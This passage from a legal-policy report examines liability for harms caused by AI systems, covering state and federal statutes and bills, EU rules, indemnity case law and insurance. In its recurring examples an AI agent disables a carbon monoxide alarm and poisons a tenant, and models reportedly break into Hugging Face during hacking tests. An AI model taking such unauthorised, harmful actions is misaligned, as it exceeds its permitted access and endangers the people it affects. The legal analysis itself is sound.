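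Holding the developer liable needn't release anyone else. The tenant can sue all three companies, and the landlord is still liable for its own negligence. If the developer paid for everything instead, deployers might become careless. The landlord, for example, would have less reason to keep the alarm out of the agent's reach.

Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a middle course that would extend a rule similar to product liability's malfunction doctrine to negligence. Under that doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from an accident that ordinarily happens only when something is defective. Under his proposal, if a model does something very like an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would allow a related inference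 about design defects, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

Ramakrishnan's rule would work well for the break-in at Hugging Face, because the conduct resembled a crime and OpenAI filled every role. It would help the tenant less. An agent that turns off a carbon monoxide alarm has plainly malfunctioned, but the malfunction doesn't show whose part failed. The developer would blame the instruction, and the vendor would blame the model. A court could let the claim against both companies go to the jury, which would give each a reason to produce records that implicate the other.

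## What have legislators changed or proposed?

Judges made most of the rules that would decide the tenant's case, and legislators have so far changed few of them. California and Connecticut have barred a defense that defendants might have used. Other laws impose duties on the companies that make AI systems and on those that use them, but an injured person often can't sue under these laws. The bills that would most change who pays are in Congress, and none has passed.

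Most of these texts use "developer" to mean anyone who designs or substantially changes the system. A vendor of hiring software is therefore usually a developer, even if it did not train the underlying model.

### An excuse that no longer works

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The rule is the same for developers and users, and it doesn't allocate liability among them. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may present evidence that others were at fault. For example, a landlord sued over harm involving AI software could still blame the vendor.

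The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Its only example of a defendant trying this argument was Air Canada, which lost. Two business groups feared that the bill would exclude any evidence of how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three.

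AB 316's exception for foreseeability may still allow much of the argument that the law bars. A landlord cannot argue that an agent turned off an alarm by itself, but can argue that nobody could have expected it to, and the evidence for both arguments is much the same. AB 316 matters more against a theory like Yao's, which ends a user's vicarious liability when the software adopts a goal of its own, because a Californian user could hardly rely on that alone.

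Connecticut's rule covers only discrimination by employers. Section 13 of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) provides that using automated hiring technology "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. Governor Ned Lamont signed the act, Senate Bill 5, on 27 May 2026 (Law and the Workplace, 2026). The provision changes little, because buying a tool was never a defence under federal law either.

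The next sentence of section 13 is more important because it lets the state's human rights commission or a court consider a company's bias testing, including how recent the tests were, what they found and what the company did about it. An insurer that found a gap and fixed it could cite that in its defense, but ignoring the gap would help the applicant prove her case. To use its tests in its defense, a company would probably have to give up the secrecy that protected Workday's. An older clause of the same statute makes age bias harder to test for by generally barring employers from asking for a date of birth or graduation date on an initial application.

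The employer is the natural defendant under section 13. A vendor might be liable under a separate clause that forbids any person to aid or abet discrimination, but Mobley's similar claim in California failed.

### Separate duties for makers and users

The rest of Connecticut's hiring rules apply to tools that employers deploy from October 2027. Before making a decision, the employer must give the applicant a written notice that includes the tool's trade name, the kinds of data it will analyse and the sources of that data. The 57-year-old applicant would then know which vendor to investigate. The vendor must give the employer the information needed for the notice, unless it is a trade secret. The duty applies only to technology marketed, configured or sold for employment decisions, so it mostly doesn't cover a company that supplies only a general-purpose model.

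*Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what information a vendor has to create, so an employer could ask for something the vendor has never measured. It also describes a pilot scheme, starting in July 2027, under which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems. The assessments can serve as evidence in some private lawsuits but do not protect anyone from liability.

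Colorado passed a broad AI statute in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The original law would have required makers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops that duty. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans.

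*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the main duties under Colorado's new AI law. The maker of an automated decision tool must tell the deployer what the tool is for, its known limits and what kinds of data it was trained on. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data or ask for a meaningful human review.

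According to the same report, when someone sues over the tool under Colorado's discrimination laws, the statute also divides liability between the maker and the deployer according to fault. The maker is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. Suppose a court awards the applicant $100,000 and puts 70 percent of the fault on the maker. If each company owes only its own share and the maker is bankrupt, she recovers $30,000. The "as intended" condition gives makers a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. A maker whose manual forbids automatic rejections, but whose product makes them easy, would probably argue that the insurer misused the tool.

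Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the statute itself, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each missing explanation counted as one violation, an insurer that rejected 392 people without explaining why could in theory owe $7.84 million. But until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

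The attorney general's office has also told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding, and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it. Zweifel-Keegan still gave the January date in *A view from DC* (2026) in late November.

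An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act imposes duties on employers but not on AI vendors. It forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring or promotion, or to use postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. An applicant who wants to sue a vendor therefore still needs a theory like Mobley's.

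The EU AI Act calls the maker of a system its "provider" and treats hiring tools as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell applicants that it is in use. A deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by repurposing a general-purpose one for a high-risk use. An insurer that built its own hiring agent from a general-purpose chatbot would therefore take on the provider's duties.

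The EU AI Act's rules for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act. The rules for hiring tools are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

| Law | Who has duties | Applies to hiring from | Can the applicant sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, discrimination rule | Employer | October 2026 | Yes, after going to the state commission |
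| Connecticut, notice rules | Vendor and employer | October 2027 | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Vendor and employer | January 2027 | No, but she can still sue under state discrimination law |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer | January 2026 | Yes, after going to the state agency |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer | December 2027 | Not for damages, but she can complain to a regulator |

### The AI LEAD Act

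The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat every AI system as a product, which would end OpenAI's dispute over whether ChatGPT is one. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also be strictly liable if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". Individuals, groups of claimants and federal or state attorneys general could sue.

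The bill also defines harm more broadly than ordinary product liability does, because it includes "financial or reputational injury". The restaurants that lost their bookings could therefore sue the maker of the coding agent. The rejected applicant might argue that a biased score is a design defect, which would let her sue the vendor without proving that the vendor was the insurer's legal agent. But she would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and a court might doubt that legislators meant the bill to cover hiring scores.

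Deployers would get much more protection. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is in the case and can pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that did neither. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. A business that buys an AI agent from a failing start-up would therefore take on the start-up's liability, though it could try to recover the money later.

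The bill is unclear about how much each company owes when both are at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. "Jointly and severally liable" suggests that each could owe the whole sum, but "the portion of harm" suggests that each owes only a share, so a court would have to decide which to follow.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The bill has not passed. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only one enacted law in August 2026, a law against publishing sexual images without consent.

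### Two proposals after Hugging Face

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the federal hacking statute, which now requires intentional access. It followed a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 and has not passed.

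Another Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), gives the fullest description of the bill. Under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The developer's test is much easier to meet. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could not deny knowing about that ability, and the argument would be about its safeguards. As more general-purpose models learn to hack, most leading developers will be in the same position. The bill will then in effect make them criminally liable for negligence, which is a severe standard for a crime whose main element has been intent.

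Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which she has released only as a draft, would go further in civil cases. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

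The CLAIM Act would make the developer liable in the cases Weil describes, where everyone is careful and the victim would otherwise get nothing. The usual reasoning behind respondeat superior would instead make the business that replaced its staff with software liable.

### One injury under three rules

Suppose the tenant's landlord was the only careless party. The heating agent didn't need access to the carbon monoxide alarm, but the landlord gave it access to save an hour of setup. The vendor and the model developer had tested their products with reasonable care.

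| Rule | Likely defendant | What the tenant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316, with California negligence law | Landlord | Giving the agent access to the alarm was careless and led to her injury |
| AI LEAD Act | Vendor, model developer or both | The product was defective and the defect led to her injury |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | The agent caused her injury |

Under AB 316, the landlord can't argue in defense that the agent acted by itself, so the case is about the decision to connect the alarm. The tenant could also sue the vendor under ordinary product liability law, but AB 316 doesn't help her prove a defect.

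Under the AI LEAD Act, the landlord would probably be dismissed from the case early. The landlord was careless to give the software too much access, but used it to run a boiler, as the vendor intended. The landlord might remain in the case if the manual had told clients not to give the software access to alarms. After a dismissal, the tenant would have to prove that a product two companies tested carefully was defective, and she may fail. She should therefore also sue the landlord for negligence under state law. The bill's dismissal rule covers only claims under the bill, and the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

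Under the CLAIM Act, she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The final bill's definition of "developer" would determine whether she sues the vendor or the model developer, and so could decide whether a small software firm or one of the largest AI companies pays. The landlord, which could have prevented the injury most cheaply, might pay nothing unless it was held liable under state negligence law or through a claim for contribution.

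### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration says it would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes the same view.

This policy works only if the lawsuits can succeed, and Weil doubts that they always can. One remedy would be new regulation. Hawley has called for it, including liability for agents' attacks, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his call as at odds with the White House's position. The administration has also turned against disparate-impact claims, which rejected applicants usually need.

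The federal government has also tried to displace state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Only Congress can override a state statute by legislation, and a court can strike one down only if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of models, according to ArcaMax. Illinois's rules for employers would survive, as would most of Colorado's and Connecticut's. AB 316 probably would too, because it limits what a defendant can argue after an injury and applies equally to users. Ordinary negligence and product liability law is not specific to AI. Many observers think the draft is unlikely to pass, according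 to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Trahan, who wrote the strictest liability proposal, is one of the draft's two main sponsors, so she also supports limits on what states may require of developers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft combines the two aims. According to a summary from her office, the draft borrows the AI LEAD Act's rules for developers and deployers. It would also override some state AI regulations, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that states could still give people greater protection. A company that wants a single set of national rules might therefore face a new federal liability regime and still be subject to many of the state laws.

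## Can the parties shift the loss among themselves?

A company that pays an injured person may be able to shift some or all of the loss through a right of contribution from others at fault, an indemnity in its contract or an insurance policy. Federal law restricts contribution and indemnity in discrimination cases, so an employer may be unable to enforce its hiring vendor's signed promise to cover the loss.

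### Northwest Airlines pays alone

From 1947 to 1974, Northwest Airlines paid its male cabin attendants more than its female ones, under collective agreements it had signed in response to union demands. The women sued the airline but not the unions. The airline faced a bill of more than $20 million and asked the unions to pay part of it.

In *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Transport Workers Union of America* (1981), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part refused to let an airline seek contribution from unions for its liability under Title VII and the Equal Pay Act. The Court assumed that the unions shared the blame and that making the airline pay everything was unfair. But neither statute mentions contribution, and Congress wrote both to regulate employers, not to protect them. The Court held that federal judges could not add a remedy Congress had left out. It was debatable whether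 contribution would help or hinder enforcement, since the EEOC argued one side in the appeals court and the other in the Supreme Court.

The Court said in a footnote that its decision does not concern a court's power to make orders against everyone named in a properly filed EEOC charge. If an applicant names both the employer and the vendor, a judge might therefore divide the back pay between them directly. The Court also considered only federal rights, and did not decide whether an employer could rely on state law or a contract.

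### Promises to cover the whole loss

Archstone, a property developer, settled a lawsuit over 71 apartment properties that were not accessible to disabled people. Niles Bolton, an architecture firm, had designed 15 of them and had promised in its contracts to indemnify Archstone. Fixing those 15 cost more than $2.5 million, and Archstone wanted Niles Bolton to pay.

In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), the Fourth Circuit held that federal housing and disability law overrode the promise. Judge Shedd reasoned that an owner who can pass on the entire cost of a violation has less incentive to prevent one. Archstone's claims for breach of contract and negligence failed too, because they still sought 100 percent of its losses at those sites. The court did not decide whether a genuine claim for contribution would survive.

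Three months earlier, in *EEOC v. Blockbuster Inc*, a trial judge in the District of Maryland had extended the lower court's ruling against Archstone to Title VII. The judge ruled that Blockbuster could not make a staffing firm pay for the alleged harassment of workers at Blockbuster's warehouse, even though the firm had agreed to cover such claims.

The most recent case is the closest to hiring software, because it concerns a recycling company, TCI of Alabama, that found its labourers entirely through staffing firms. The EEOC alleged that TCI had told the firms not to send women, partly because women would "distract" the men. TCI replied that the firms had promised to refer applicants lawfully and to cover its losses if they didn't. *Third-Party Complaint Dismissed With Prejudice After Alabama Federal Court Finds Parties' Indemnity* (Maatman, Schaller and Quay, 2026) reports that the judge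 threw out this claim in March 2026. He thought it would undermine federal policy if TCI could ask others to help it break the law and then have them pay when it got caught.

TCI settled with the EEOC for $2.6 million in July, according to *Recycling Co. Strikes $2.6M Deal In EEOC Sex Bias Suit* (Elletson, 2026). The EEOC had already sued one of the staffing firms separately, according to *EEOC Sues Staffing Company in Alabama for Sex-Based Hiring Bias* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

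### Promises to pay for one's own share

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been more willing to enforce contracts that make each company pay for its own mistakes. Two disabled people sued Los Angeles over a bus station they could not use, and the city sued the companies responsible for designing and building it. Judge Smith's opinion in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017) allowed the city's claims because the contracts made the companies pay only for what their own actions had caused, leaving the city to bear the rest. If federal law blocked such claims, contractors could often avoid paying, because people tend to sue the public body they deal with.

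Some later courts have followed this approach. In Tennessee, a wheelchair user sued over an apartment complex, and a previous owner and one of the developers brought in the architect, again Niles Bolton. In *George v. Overall Creek Apartments, LLC* (2024), Judge Trauger barred indemnity but allowed contribution under the Fair Housing Act. She found that an earlier decision barring both had never explained how making each wrongdoer pay its share would frustrate the statute. But Holland, a writer on construction law, describes an appellate court that followed the Fourth Circuit and rejected even a public authority's breach-of-contract claim against its designer.

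A clause limited to each side's own violations can also fail under Title VII. In *Thurmond v. Drive Automotive Industries of America, Inc.* (2013), a factory and a staffing firm had agreed to such a clause. After a temporary worker sued the factory over harassment, Judge Cain dismissed the factory's claim against the firm. He reasoned that there was no loss to share because the worker had sued only the factory, over its own conduct. Several other cases had allowed indemnity, but he distinguished them because their claimants had sued both parties to the contract. In one of these, *Gibbs-Alfano v. Burton* (2002), the Second Circuit revived an indemnity claim after a discrimination settlement in which nobody admitted liability, according to the commentary site Casemine.

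### Would an AI vendor's promise hold up?

These cases involve staffing firms, architects and builders, not software. Chang expects indemnities to divide the loss between vendors and employers but does not discuss these cases. They are a serious obstacle to dividing the loss this way, because the employer is itself liable for a biased tool it bought. On the reasoning in *Blockbuster*, a vendor's promise to cover the employer's whole liability would be unenforceable.

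The policy behind the TCI decision is much weaker when the employer did not know about the bias. TCI allegedly gave the unlawful instruction, while an employer that bought a score it could not inspect is less at fault. A vendor that has to pay for bad scoring also has a reason to improve it. A court in the Ninth Circuit could use *AECOM* to enforce a clause requiring the vendor to pay "to the extent" that its scoring caused the loss. An employer would be wise to ask for that wording instead of a promise to cover all losses. However, *AECOM* concerned disability access to public services, so a vendor could argue that Title VII is different.

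Vendors face the same problem when they try to shift liability to their customers. If a vendor is liable as the employer's agent, it has also broken the statute. A clause that makes the customer cover every claim about the software would shift all of the vendor's responsibility to someone else, which the Fourth Circuit refused to let Archstone do.

Age claims are more complicated because the ADEA borrows many of its remedies from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage statute. Epstein Becker Green's *Time Is Money* reports that courts are split on whether employers can enforce indemnities for wage claims. The 57-year-old applicant's employer could cite the decisions that enforced them.

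Outside discrimination law, the companies have more freedom to shift the loss. Most states allow contribution between companies liable for the same injury, and businesses can generally agree to cover liability for each other's negligence if the contract is clear. The landlord whose AI agent turned off a carbon monoxide alarm could pay the tenant and claim a share from the vendor.

### What the contracts provide

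The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects many of the first big disputes over AI agents to be between businesses and their vendors. Deployers can ask for indemnities against malfunctions, privacy violations and unauthorised actions. Vendors can disclaim liability, cap damages and make human oversight a condition of the agreement. Baker Botts, another law firm, suggests that deployers also ask for audit rights and cover against regulators' enforcement actions.

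An oversight condition could be the vendor's best protection. If the contract requires a recruiter to review every rejection and the recruiter approves them all without reading them, the employer has probably broken the contract, and the vendor can refuse to indemnify it.

Model developers limit their liability in much the same way. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic capped the company's liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain claims that the service infringed intellectual property, but that promise would not cover a discrimination claim. Both left the customer to judge whether an output was suitable for its purpose and needed human review. Under such a cap, a hiring vendor that spent $150,000 on a model in the year before a claim could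 recover at most about that much from the developer, however large the judgment against the vendor.

None of these terms binds the applicant or the tenant, who never agreed to them. The AI LEAD Act would also restrict some of the terms between the companies.

### A $5 million award

Suppose a court holds an employer and its vendor jointly and severally liable for $5 million in back pay to a group of applicants. The vendor promised to indemnify the employer for discrimination caused by its software, but the contract caps the vendor's liability to the employer at $200,000. Suppose also that the vendor is 60 percent at fault.

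The applicants can collect $5 million in total, from either company or both. The table shows who bears the loss afterwards under three possible rules.

| The applicants collect from | No contribution or indemnity | Indemnity up to the cap | Contribution by fault, with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer | Employer $5m | Employer $4.8m, vendor $0.2m | Employer $2m, vendor $3m |
| The vendor | Vendor $5m | Vendor $5m | Employer $2m, vendor $3m |
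| The employer, because the vendor has no money | Employer $5m | Employer $5m | Employer $5m |

The first column shows roughly what *Northwest* and the TCI decision would produce. Whichever company the applicants collect from then bears the loss, whatever its share of the fault. The applicants will usually choose the company that can pay soonest.

The second column shows that the promise is worth little to the employer even if a court enforces it. The cap limits only what the vendor owes the employer, so it does not protect the vendor when the applicants collect from the vendor directly.

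The third column depends on whether a court allows contribution under state law and on the wording of the cap. If the cap covers every claim connected with the contract, the employer can recover only $200,000 of the vendor's $3 million share. The vendor could still recover the employer's full $2 million share, because the cap limits only the vendor's liability.

An insolvent vendor may pay its creditors part of what it owes. If it pays ten cents on the dollar, the employer's $200,000 indemnity claim yields $20,000, and a $3 million contribution claim would yield $300,000. An applicant who sues only the vendor bears the risk of insolvency herself. If the group in this example had sued only the vendor, it would have received $500,000 of its $5 million.

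### Insurance

Many employers have employment practices insurance, which covers discrimination claims by applicants as well as employees. A vendor is not the applicant's employer, so it may need a different policy, and insurance for technology companies often excludes discrimination claims. California bars insurance for losses a policyholder wilfully causes, which makes a disparate-impact claim easier to insure than a claim of intentional discrimination.

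Insurers have begun to exclude other harms when they involve AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other injuries, including defamation, if they arise from generative AI. A landlord with that exclusion might have to pay the poisoned tenant out of its own funds. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. Because insurers choose whether to add such exclusions, two businesses using the same AI agent may have very different cover.

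Specialist policies fill part of the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95 to 85 percent. Such a policy would help with a model that deteriorates, but it may not help with a hiring tool that was biased from the start and still works as it did in testing.

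Insurance exposes a weakness in the argument against indemnities. Courts refuse to let an employer pass its liability to a vendor because the employer might stop being careful, yet they generally let it pass much of the same liability to an insurer. Insurers respond to risk by raising premiums or requiring bias tests, but only the vendor can change the scoring.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

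Economists who study liability often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in the 1960s and 1970s. The argument depends on the assumption that a company will pay for a precaution that costs less than the liability it avoids.

Suppose 50 employers use the same hiring tool, and there is a 20 percent chance that its scoring is biased. If it is, each employer's applicants will together lose $500,000, for a total of $25 million, so the expected loss is $5 million. The vendor could find and remove the bias for $300,000. Each employer could instead detect it with a $40,000 audit and stop using the tool, but the 50 audits would cost $2 million.

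If the vendor bears the loss, it fixes the tool for $300,000. If the employers bear it, each faces an expected loss of $100,000 and pays for an audit, and together they spend $1.7 million more than the fix would have cost. In principle, the employers could avoid this waste by each paying the vendor $6,000 to fix the tool. This is why some economists care less about who is initially liable than about whether the parties can bargain.

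Bargaining often fails in practice. A small employer usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. It may not know that the tool needs fixing, and it has little reason to pay for a repair that also benefits 49 other businesses. A large employer can negotiate a better indemnity, but that does not necessarily make the tool safer.

A low cap can also remove the vendor's incentive to fix the bias. If each employer pays $20,000 a year and the cap equals a year's fees, the vendor owes its customers at most $1 million. Its expected liability to them is 20 percent of that, or $200,000, which is less than the $300,000 cost of the repair. Insolvency has the same effect even without a contractual cap. A vendor with only $1 million in assets cannot lose more than that, even if applicants sue it directly for $25 million, so it would save money by leaving the bias in place.

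Which party can most easily prevent a loss also depends on the cause. The vendor can most easily correct hidden scoring, while the employer can most easily require that a person read each application before it is rejected. When both companies could have helped prevent the loss, putting all of it on one leaves the other with too little reason to act.

*Contribution Between Parties to a Discriminatory Collective Bargaining Agreement*, a law review note on unions and employers, proposes letting victims recover all their back pay from any party to the agreement, then dividing the bill among the parties based only on deterrence. Applied to hiring software, that approach would favour clauses like the ones in *AECOM*, which make each company pay for the harm it caused. The employer would still owe the applicants the full amount if the vendor went bankrupt, so it would have good reason to check the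 vendor's finances and insurance before signing.
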